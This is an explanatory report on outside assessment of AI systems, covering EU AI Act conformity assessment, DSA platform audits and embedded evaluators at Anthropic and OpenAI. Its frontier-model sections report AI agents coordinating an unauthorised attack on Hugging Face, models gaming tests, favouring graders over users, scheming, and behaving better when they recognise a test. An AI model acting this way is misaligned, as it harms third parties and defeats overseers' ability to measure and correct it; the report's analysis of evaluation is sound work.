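Many of the AI Act's duties depend on a system's "intended purpose", which is the use the developer (the "provider" in the Act) has in mind, including the context and conditions of use. The evidence for this purpose includes instructions, technical documents and advertising, so a developer who advertises a tool as a way to rank job applicants can't rely on a manual that describes it as a scheduling aid.

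The intended purpose largely determines whether a system is high-risk. The Act lists sensitive areas such as hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing and border control. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but the same software probably isn't if it ranks customer complaints. A developer may decide that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk, but must then document its reasoning, register the system and show the assessment to any authority that asks. Like US insurers, European developers therefore have some say in which of their systems get close scrutiny.

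AI inside a physical product can be high-risk if it is a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrows this category by limiting safety functions to those the developer intends to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. This excludes features that only add convenience or efficiency. But according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a system can be high-risk even without a safety purpose if it could realistically fail in a dangerous way. For example, software meant only to save energy in a lift could qualify if a fault might open the doors between floors.

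The developer of a high-risk system must also prepare a technical file describing the intended purpose, the main design choices and assumptions, the origin of the data, the arrangements for human oversight, and the tests with their results. The file must state what the developer designed the system to optimise. For the US care-management algorithm, that would have been future cost, which the insurance regulators' form has no place to record. Someone would still have had to ask whether cost was a good proxy for need.

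### Who does the assessment

A "conformity assessment" checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. The developer either does the assessment itself or brings in a "notified body", an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.

The developer's own assessment, which the Act calls internal control, has three steps, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The developer checks its quality management system, compares the technical file with the requirements, and verifies that it designed the system, and will monitor it, as the file describes. It then signs a declaration that the system conforms.

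| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, public benefits, critical infrastructure, policing, migration, courts | The developer |
| Biometrics, if the developer has fully applied official standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the developer has applied only part of them | A notified body |
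| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Depends on the law for that product |

The developer can choose any notified body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, unless the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions. In those cases, a public supervisor acts as the notified body.

Most of the models in the earlier examples would therefore need no outside assessor in Europe. Hiring software, the hypothetical bank's loan model and Amsterdam's Smart Check would all go through internal control, which is first-party work in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. Medical device law would probably require a notified body to assess a sepsis alert. Some product laws let manufacturers rely on official standards instead of an outside body, and the 2026 amendment confirms that they can keep doing so when they add high-risk AI.

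#### What a notified body examines

A notified body must be independent of the developer and its competitors. It reviews the developer's quality management system and technical file, and can get full access to the training and test data where it needs them. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and must run its own tests if the developer's don't satisfy it.

The reviewer can inspect the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable methods have failed and it has given reasons for the request. This order makes sense for protecting trade secrets, but a reviewer who doesn't suspect a hidden fault will have trouble justifying a search for one.

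A system that passes gets a certificate valid for up to four years, or up to five if it is part of a regulated product. During that time, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system. The Act's requirements are mainly about risk, so a system could pass without anyone showing that it works better than the method it replaces.

#### When a change requires a new assessment

A developer has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the developer didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the developer specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

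In the invented housing example, the vendor's updated model in September might well be a substantial modification. The other department's use of the scores to look for fraud might be one too, because it changes the tool's purpose. But nobody modified the tool when the factory closed and different families applied. It could have become much less accurate without triggering a new assessment, and only monitoring would have revealed the change.

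### Later dates, and why

The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment moved that date to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on July 27, less than a week before the original deadline.

The EU postponed the duties because the system for checking them wasn't ready. The amendment's preamble mentions late standards and delays in setting up national arrangements for conformity assessment. The law firm CMS also mentions late guidance. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that, with the extra time, companies should have the standards before the duties begin. A July timeline from the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) showed that the Commission had yet to issue guidelines on risk and quality management.

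To get more assessors, the EU is letting notified bodies that already work under product law assess high-risk AI, on certain conditions, for 18 months from July 27, 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for products start, so these bodies will need designation under the AI Act to continue. The amendment lets them submit a single application even if they are designated under several product laws.

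The European Commission will itself assess a system before sale if the system needs an outside assessment and is supervised by the Commission's AI Office. The developer can't choose a different assessor in these cases. The AI Office supervises, among others, many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company.

### The yearly audit of large platforms

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services include social networks, marketplaces, search engines, pornography sites and Wikipedia. Auditors check them against a long list of duties, many of them unrelated to AI. The auditors also have to examine AI models, because platforms use them to recommend posts, target advertising, remove illegal content and estimate users' ages.

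Under Article 37 of the DSA, the platform pays for the audit, chooses the auditor and has to check that the auditor is independent. The auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the year before the audit, and can't sell it any in the year after. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which contains the detailed audit rules, counts consultancy, training and one-off tests of moderation systems as related services. A firm that audits the platform's accounts is still eligible.

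Auditors have broad rights of access under these rules, unlike auditors of hiring tools in New York, who may see only a spreadsheet. The platform must give its auditors the data they need, including personal data, and access to its algorithms, test environments, staff, premises and contractors. It must not influence their methods or conclusions.

#### The platform's own benchmarks

Many DSA duties are vague. For example, a platform that minors can use must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect them. The auditor turns such duties into audit criteria by starting from the benchmarks the platform itself uses to monitor compliance.

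Under the Commission's rules, an auditor can conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and needs a high but not absolute level of confidence in whichever conclusion it reaches. The auditor should choose "positive with comments" if a platform complies according to its own benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them. For example, a platform might meet its target of answering 90% of reports of illegal content within 72 hours, but the auditor might think 72 hours is too slow.

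If the overall opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific fixes and a timetable. The platform then has a month to set out what it will do. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures. It must publish the audit report within three months, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

### What the published audits concluded

The first audit reports appeared in late 2024 and the second round a year later. KPMG, which also sells these audits, compares the two rounds in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

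| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025, 19 services got a negative overall opinion. Stripchat, a pornography site, got the only positive opinion without comments, and Snapchat got a positive opinion with comments. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion. Temu and XNXX had not published a report by December 2025.

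Failing one duty is usually enough to make the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinions look much worse than the conclusions on individual duties and are a poor measure of how serious a platform's problems are. Even the count for the first round is uncertain. KPMG's 84% means 16 of 19 services, but Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18, perhaps because it treated reports without a clear overall opinion differently.

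The conclusions on individual duties improved, but the percentages leave out every duty on which the auditor couldn't reach a conclusion. Such duties were most common at Facebook and Instagram, mainly because of Commission investigations, and at Zalando, where the auditor lacked evidence. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of them in 2025. It is unclear from the counts whether Wikipedia got worse or its auditor got stricter.

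In 2025, platforms most often failed the requirement to promptly tell people who reported content what the platform had decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave a negative conclusion on this requirement, which has little to do with AI, in 43% of the reports.

### How auditors tested recommender systems

A recommender system determines which posts or videos each user sees. Large platforms must explain the system's main parameters, let users switch between options where there are several, and provide at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling.

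The Commission's rules call for tests of such algorithms. These tests can include runs in simulated environments, attempts to make the system misbehave, or independent checks of the platform's accuracy figures. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined what auditors reported doing at four platforms in the first round of audits.

At YouTube, the auditor EY compared recommendations before and after changing a user's options and concluded that the options influenced the system. At Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that users could easily find and change the options. Its reports on these two separate services were nearly identical. At TikTok, KPMG said it couldn't get enough evidence that the options had worked properly throughout the audit period, because the systems had changed so often.

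TikTok's audit reached a negative conclusion on this duty, while the other platforms passed. KPMG's admission may reflect its own caution more than any problem particular to TikTok, since the other platforms' recommender systems also change constantly. Solarova and colleagues found that, elsewhere too, auditors who admitted the limits of their work gave worse marks than those who made confident claims without publishing figures. EY, for example, wrote that it had validated YouTube's sorting of adults and minors "with reasonable accuracy" but gave no accuracy figure.

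The researchers read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain more. But outsiders cannot judge a report's conclusion when the public version leaves out the method and the numbers.

A better test would imitate users. An auditor could create 200 accounts, have them all watch the same cookery videos, and turn off profiling for half of them. If the feeds of those 100 accounts still fill with cookery, the option probably doesn't work. Repeating the test each month would show whether an update had broken the option. *Beyond the Checkbox* proposes this kind of test, though choices such as how long each session lasts can alter the result. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) suggests starting with a specific scenario of harm, which would help an auditor decide what to measure.

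Such tests would also make auditors less dependent on the platform's own description of its algorithm. In one study that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts that had never posted a comment.

In 2025 no auditor gave a negative conclusion on recommender systems. A year earlier, 13% to 25% of conclusions were negative, depending on the duty. KPMG thinks platforms improved, but it also found that auditors disclosed their testing methods inconsistently, so some of the change could come from the auditors. Many platforms still didn't explain clearly how much weight each parameter carries.

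### When the Commission investigates too

The Commission can investigate and fine platforms whatever their auditors conclude. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than other auditors, including on duties that the Commission was investigating. X then hired BDO instead, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025).

BDO gave X no negative conclusion on any individual duty, according to KPMG. It did give X a negative overall opinion, because of the number of open Commission investigations. In December 2025, soon after the second round of reports came out, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its public archive of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to access. BDO and the Commission may have examined different periods, since the audit published by X (2025) covers August 2024 to June 2025 and the Commission's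 case began earlier. Even so, BDO's conclusions on individual duties gave readers little reason to expect a fine.

The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because of the open investigations. An auditor may reasonably not want to prejudge a legal case, but the Commission tends to investigate the most important duties, so the audits are often least informative where the public most needs them. FTI's first report on X shows that an auditor can reach its own conclusions during an investigation.

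A negative audit opinion doesn't predict a fine. AliExpress and Wikipedia both had one in 2025, and the Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. It has also fined Temu, one of the two services that had no published audit in December 2025. AliExpress and Temu together account for 86% of the €870 million in DSA fines so far, according to Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*.

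The Commission has also set stricter expectations than some auditors did. Platforms must not show minors advertising based on profiling if they know "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. In the first round of audits, EY accepted the age Meta's users stated as the test of reasonable certainty. In its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, the Commission says that asking users their age isn't enough, although those guidelines cover general safety measures, not the advertising ban.

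### Criticisms and replies

Under the AI Act, most developers of high-risk systems will assess their own systems, which is an obvious objection to the law. According to the Act's preamble, outside certifiers have experience with product safety but little with other kinds of AI, so the EU should limit their role at first. The Commission can extend outside assessment to more systems later, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

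Outside assessors are scarce, as the delays show. This is a reason to wait for them, but it is not evidence that self-assessment works. Even careful developers can miss faults, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. National authorities can inspect systems after sale, but they have to know which ones to inspect.

Critics of the DSA worry that a few firms do much of the auditing and depend on the platforms for their fees. EY audited three of the four platforms in Solarova and colleagues' study. The researchers suggest rotating firms or funding audits publicly. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues for giving civil society a role in auditing AI. The Commission's rules let several firms share an audit and bring in algorithm specialists, which could help smaller firms enter the market. But the rules don't stop a platform from replacing a critical auditor, as X did.

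On vague criteria, the Commission says that auditors need room for professional judgement because services differ so much, and that audits are only one of its sources. Solarova and colleagues agree that overly rigid standards could fit some platforms badly. KPMG, though, found unusually many comments on the duty to assess risks to society and concluded that auditors need more guidance. That conclusion seems right, and the Commission could leave methods open while still requiring auditors to publish what they tested, how many times and with what result.

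Guidance can affect what platforms report. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), most companies compared their protection of children with the 2025 guidelines in the third round of reports, which platforms were still publishing in early December. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would endanger adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected that argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, but an auditor can't make a platform change.

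On December 4, 2026, the Commission gave the public six weeks to comment on how the DSA has worked, including how companies comply and what part outside groups should play in enforcement.

On August 31 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so its search function must also be audited every year (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The AI Act places separate duties on the developer of the underlying model, who can use a voluntary code of practice to help meet them. Under the 2026 amendment, DSA risk assessments and audits are also the starting point for assessing AI systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. A newly designated service's first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies it, and the auditor then has up to a year to finish. The first audit of ChatGPT may therefore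 not be public until early 2028.

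## Frontier models: outside assessors at Anthropic, OpenAI and government institutes

Customers use a frontier model for tasks as different as translating letters and writing software for a factory, so it has no single test like the one for Amsterdam's welfare model, which the city could judge by whether it picked the right applications to investigate. Reviewers instead examine what a frontier model can do, whether its safeguards hold, how it behaves when it works alone, and whether the developer's claims about it are true.

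Assessors examine capabilities because a model that is useful to most people could help a few of them do great harm. OpenAI arranged for outsiders to assess whether GPT-5, released in 2025, could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, help plan laboratory experiments or attack computer systems.

Assessors test safeguards by trying to break them. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR.

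A model's conduct is a separate question from its capability, because a model that can sabotage its developer's code may never do so, or may do so once in ten thousand tasks. Apollo Research, which often tests models for OpenAI, looks for "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues a goal its developer did not intend.

The Frontier Model Forum's three reasons for using outsiders lead to different kinds of assessment. Assessors brought in to add an independent method may try to bypass the safeguards with techniques a malicious user might use. In "supplementation", outsiders provide specialist skills or extra staff, and checking the developer's claims is not their main task. Readers who learn that outside experts tested a model therefore also need to know what the developer hired them to do.

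The concept of a target variable still applies loosely to frontier models. Developers train these models partly by rewarding outputs that a grader marks as good, so the grader's mark is a proxy for what the developer wants. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that, as this training continues, models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions. The care-management algorithm had a similar fault, because it learned to predict patients' costs but the health systems wanted to identify their needs.

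### Testing a model before release

METR and Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in summer 2026. In such tests, the developer first gives assessors access to checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors of an earlier model, o3, had received early checkpoints and then the final release candidates. Early access gives assessors time to prepare, but they need to repeat their tests on the final version because further training can change the results.

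The assessors then give the model tasks to perform. According to its *Scheming research* page, Apollo Research examined GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Apollo compared the results with those of recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. Such comparisons help assessors interpret a result. For example, if a model deceives its user in 3% of runs and its predecessor did so in 1%, the assessor has good reason to ask what changed in training.

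The results also depend on the tools the model is given. OpenAI notes that earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, asking a question and judging the answer. Current models use tools and work through many steps, so two assessors can get different results from the same model if one gives it better tools. To find out the most a model could do, an assessor has to work at drawing out its best performance.

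Outside assessors don't always get enough time to test a model. METR had relatively little time to test o3 and o4-mini in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. A low score for a dangerous capability is therefore weak evidence of safety if the assessors had to rush. METR also noted o3's tendency to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

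Assessors usually need the developer's cooperation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since 2023, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers whose models anyone can download. The list has nine reports from 2025 but only two from 2026, when METR did more work on how developers manage risk.

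The US and UK government institutes tested o3, as did METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. Government institutes don't need developers' fees, but they still need early access to the models. In April 2026 the newsletter Transformer criticised this work in an issue called *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Tests can also go wrong, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published a report on AI agents that behaved in unauthorised ways during its cybersecurity tests.

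### Why a good result may not predict conduct in use

Some bad behaviour is too rare to appear in a test. If a reviewer gives a model 1,000 tasks and sees no sabotage, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a company that runs a million tasks a week would have about 3,000 cases of sabotage among them. The reviewer can narrow this uncertainty by running more tests.

More tests won't make a reviewer's estimate more accurate if the model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it doesn't identify as tests, and in none of the tasks it does. It identifies 90% of the reviewer's tasks as tests. Out of 1,000 tasks, it treats 100 as real and misbehaves in about two of them, so the reviewer reports a rate of 0.2%. The rate in real use is 2%, ten times higher. Running 100,000 tasks would make the reviewer's estimate more precise, but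 it would still be about 0.2%.

The same problem can make a new model look better than it is. If the next version recognises 99% of the tests but otherwise behaves the same, the measured rate drops to 0.02%. The developer could then report a tenfold improvement in conduct, though only the model's ability to spot tests had improved.

Apollo and OpenAI have shown that awareness of tests and oversight affects how models behave. METR (2026) also raised this issue in its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR was concerned that the model's awareness of tests could have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's behavior, according to a machine-written summary on the site PulseAugur.

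Models may behave differently when a task looks like a test, and reviewers have some ways to reduce this problem. They can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and compare its behavior on tasks where it mentions a test with its behavior on tasks where it doesn't. This works only if the model writes down that the task looks like a test. Reviewers can also study records of the model's real work inside the company, where tasks are less likely to look like tests.

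Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two more reasons not to rely on tests of the final version. Developers use their models internally, often long before release, and some of the worst risks may arise then. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model and what staff do about a warning. An assessor who can only send prompts to the model can't examine that internal use or those procedures.

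### Checking a developer's argument

Outside assessors can examine a company as well as its model by reviewing the company's argument that the model is safe. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) published its review of the report in May, when the model was already on the market.

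Anthropic gave METR additional non-public material, and METR also used evidence from its earlier review of the sabotage report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes that evidence, which included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought it could learn little about the overall risk from the survey, because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

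METR accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is the weaker evidence, since a company might automate its research without announcing it.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research. Anthropic planned to revise its report. METR published a second review covering the expected changes, but it kept its first review and recommended that people read that one, so the revision did not hide the faults METR had found.

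### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking test used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

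OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such cases. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. Redwood Research published the full scope.

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| **Dates** | June 26 to July 13 | Earlier use of such message boards, which began by May; the agents' continuing intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after July 13 |
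| **The agents** | Which models they were, their instructions, actions and reasoning, how they cooperated, and whether they hid what they did | Whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances; whether the incident was part of a wider pattern |
| **Causes** | Whether the hacking test contributed | How the behaviour arose in training |
| **The company** | Nothing | Whether safeguards worked, how serious the security breach was, and how well OpenAI investigated and planned to fix the problem |

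The seventh question was reasonable. The hacking test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be attacked in the way the instructions require, and the investigators thought impossible tasks had led agents to look for ways to cheat. But OpenAI had an interest in an answer that partly blamed the test, and nobody was investigating OpenAI's own safeguards.

#### How more data changed the findings

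OpenAI originally planned one two-day visit. The investigators reported gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back for two more two-day visits. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, they received a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300.

Transcripts picked for signs of intrusion are poor evidence of what the other agents were doing. The broader set included nearly every agent that had used the main message board. To check for gaps, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript where an agent had written each one. They estimated that the set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from July 7 to 13.

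The additional data corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. The investigators had thought that a word in many of the messages referred to a phase of the agents' project. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

#### What the investigators could not do

About 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun the tasks with different instructions to find out what had caused the behaviour. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, though they could request data and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

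Many of the transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators relied heavily on AI to read them. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of that model. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case it described an act without making clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

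OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

The investigators also acknowledged a non-financial conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with developers, and a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. The investigators wrote that this had affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

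#### OpenAI's account

In its own technical report, quoted by Reece (2026), OpenAI attributed the behaviour partly to agents that "rarely 'gave up'", even on tasks that seemed impossible. Some tried increasingly risky strategies as they reasoned for longer.

OpenAI's account broadly agrees with what the outside investigators found, but it does not independently confirm their findings, because OpenAI collected the records behind both accounts and drew partly on the investigators' work. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope.

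According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, including of the agents' motives. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, so it was important to ask whether there was a wider pattern. The Hugging Face investigation did not address that question.

### METR inside Anthropic

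In September, after details of the incident became public, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated October 15, announced that a METR team now had "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require them to remove sensitive information from their reports but cannot veto publication.

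Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no payment from developers, but they let it use their models for free.

The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined how much AI was already speeding up AI research, a question METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking in the February report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for just over 11 weeks. They conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers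 and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Varying the assumptions gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

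Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it couldn't.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

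Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not supply the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

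### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on November 16 with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies how models work internally. The terms are narrower than those METR has at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
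| **Scope** | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and a review of its risk report | Whether models could secretly work against the developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| **Time** | Just over 11 weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| **Access** | Employee-like | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; conversations with approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
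| **Redaction** | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information, but not of a finding just because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information |
| **Other limits on publication** | No veto for Anthropic | Findings from conversations with staff need OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof | Nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |

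METR's first assessment at OpenAI will cover the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will monitor training and help find faults in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, Goodfire's work is closer to supplementation than to a check on the developer's claims.

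OpenAI has no general veto over the assessors' conclusions, but some of the terms could have a similar effect. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that it may not publish results about internal-only models. If these terms had applied to the Hugging Face investigation, the public would have learned almost nothing about the model behind 95% of the agents. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will still receive Transluce's full findings.

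Apollo's rule on conversations also restricts what it can publish. An employee might tell an assessor that a team had switched off a monitor for a week. If the assessor can't find a record of this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can publish only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

Publication may also take longer at OpenAI, whose protocols include "responsible disclosure periods" and which can ask assessors to delay a report. METR published its findings on Anthropic a week after finishing its work there.

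Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that interviews help assessors find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

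OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz acknowledges that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this, but concludes that it does not meet the promise that chief executive Sam Altman made in September.

### Security, trade secrets and speed

Developers cite security as one reason for limiting access and publication. Anthropic writes that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and OpenAI screens the people Transluce sends. Assessors reply that they can keep secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name. This lowers the risk of a leak,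 but each additional person with access still increases it.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the evidence that would best support a finding may also be what a competitor most wants. Assessors have therefore negotiated the right to explain what they couldn't do. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. SecureBio shows developers its reports in advance but keeps control of the analysis and the text. These rights help readers decide how much to trust a conclusion, but they don't let anyone outside the company examine the missing evidence.

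A developer that waits for reviewers loses time to its competitors. Assessors can avoid some of this delay by separating their reviews from product launches. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a single month, whether or not a release was due. Under this arrangement, however, a company can release a new model before anyone has finished reviewing the last one.

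Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI should end in January 2027. The two organisations intend to follow it early that year with a more complete assessment that gives broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

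## Proposals to require outside audits of frontier AI

Anthropic and OpenAI admit outside assessors under agreements that each company negotiates and could later decline to renew. Researchers, legislators and campaign groups want to make such reviews more uniform, and in some cases compulsory. They disagree about which companies to review, how much the auditor should see and, most importantly, what the auditor should judge the company against.

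### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out how an audit of a whole frontier developer might work. The auditor would look for four kinds of risk: misuse of a model, a model misbehaving on its own, theft of the model or its users' data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

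The proposed audit would cover a company's internal use of AI, its information security and its safety decisions, as well as the models it sells. The Hugging Face incident six months later supported this broad scope, since most of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased model.

Some audits have much better evidence than others, so the proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much the auditor could verify, not how safe the company is. A company that gets a good report at level 1 could still get a bad one at level 2.

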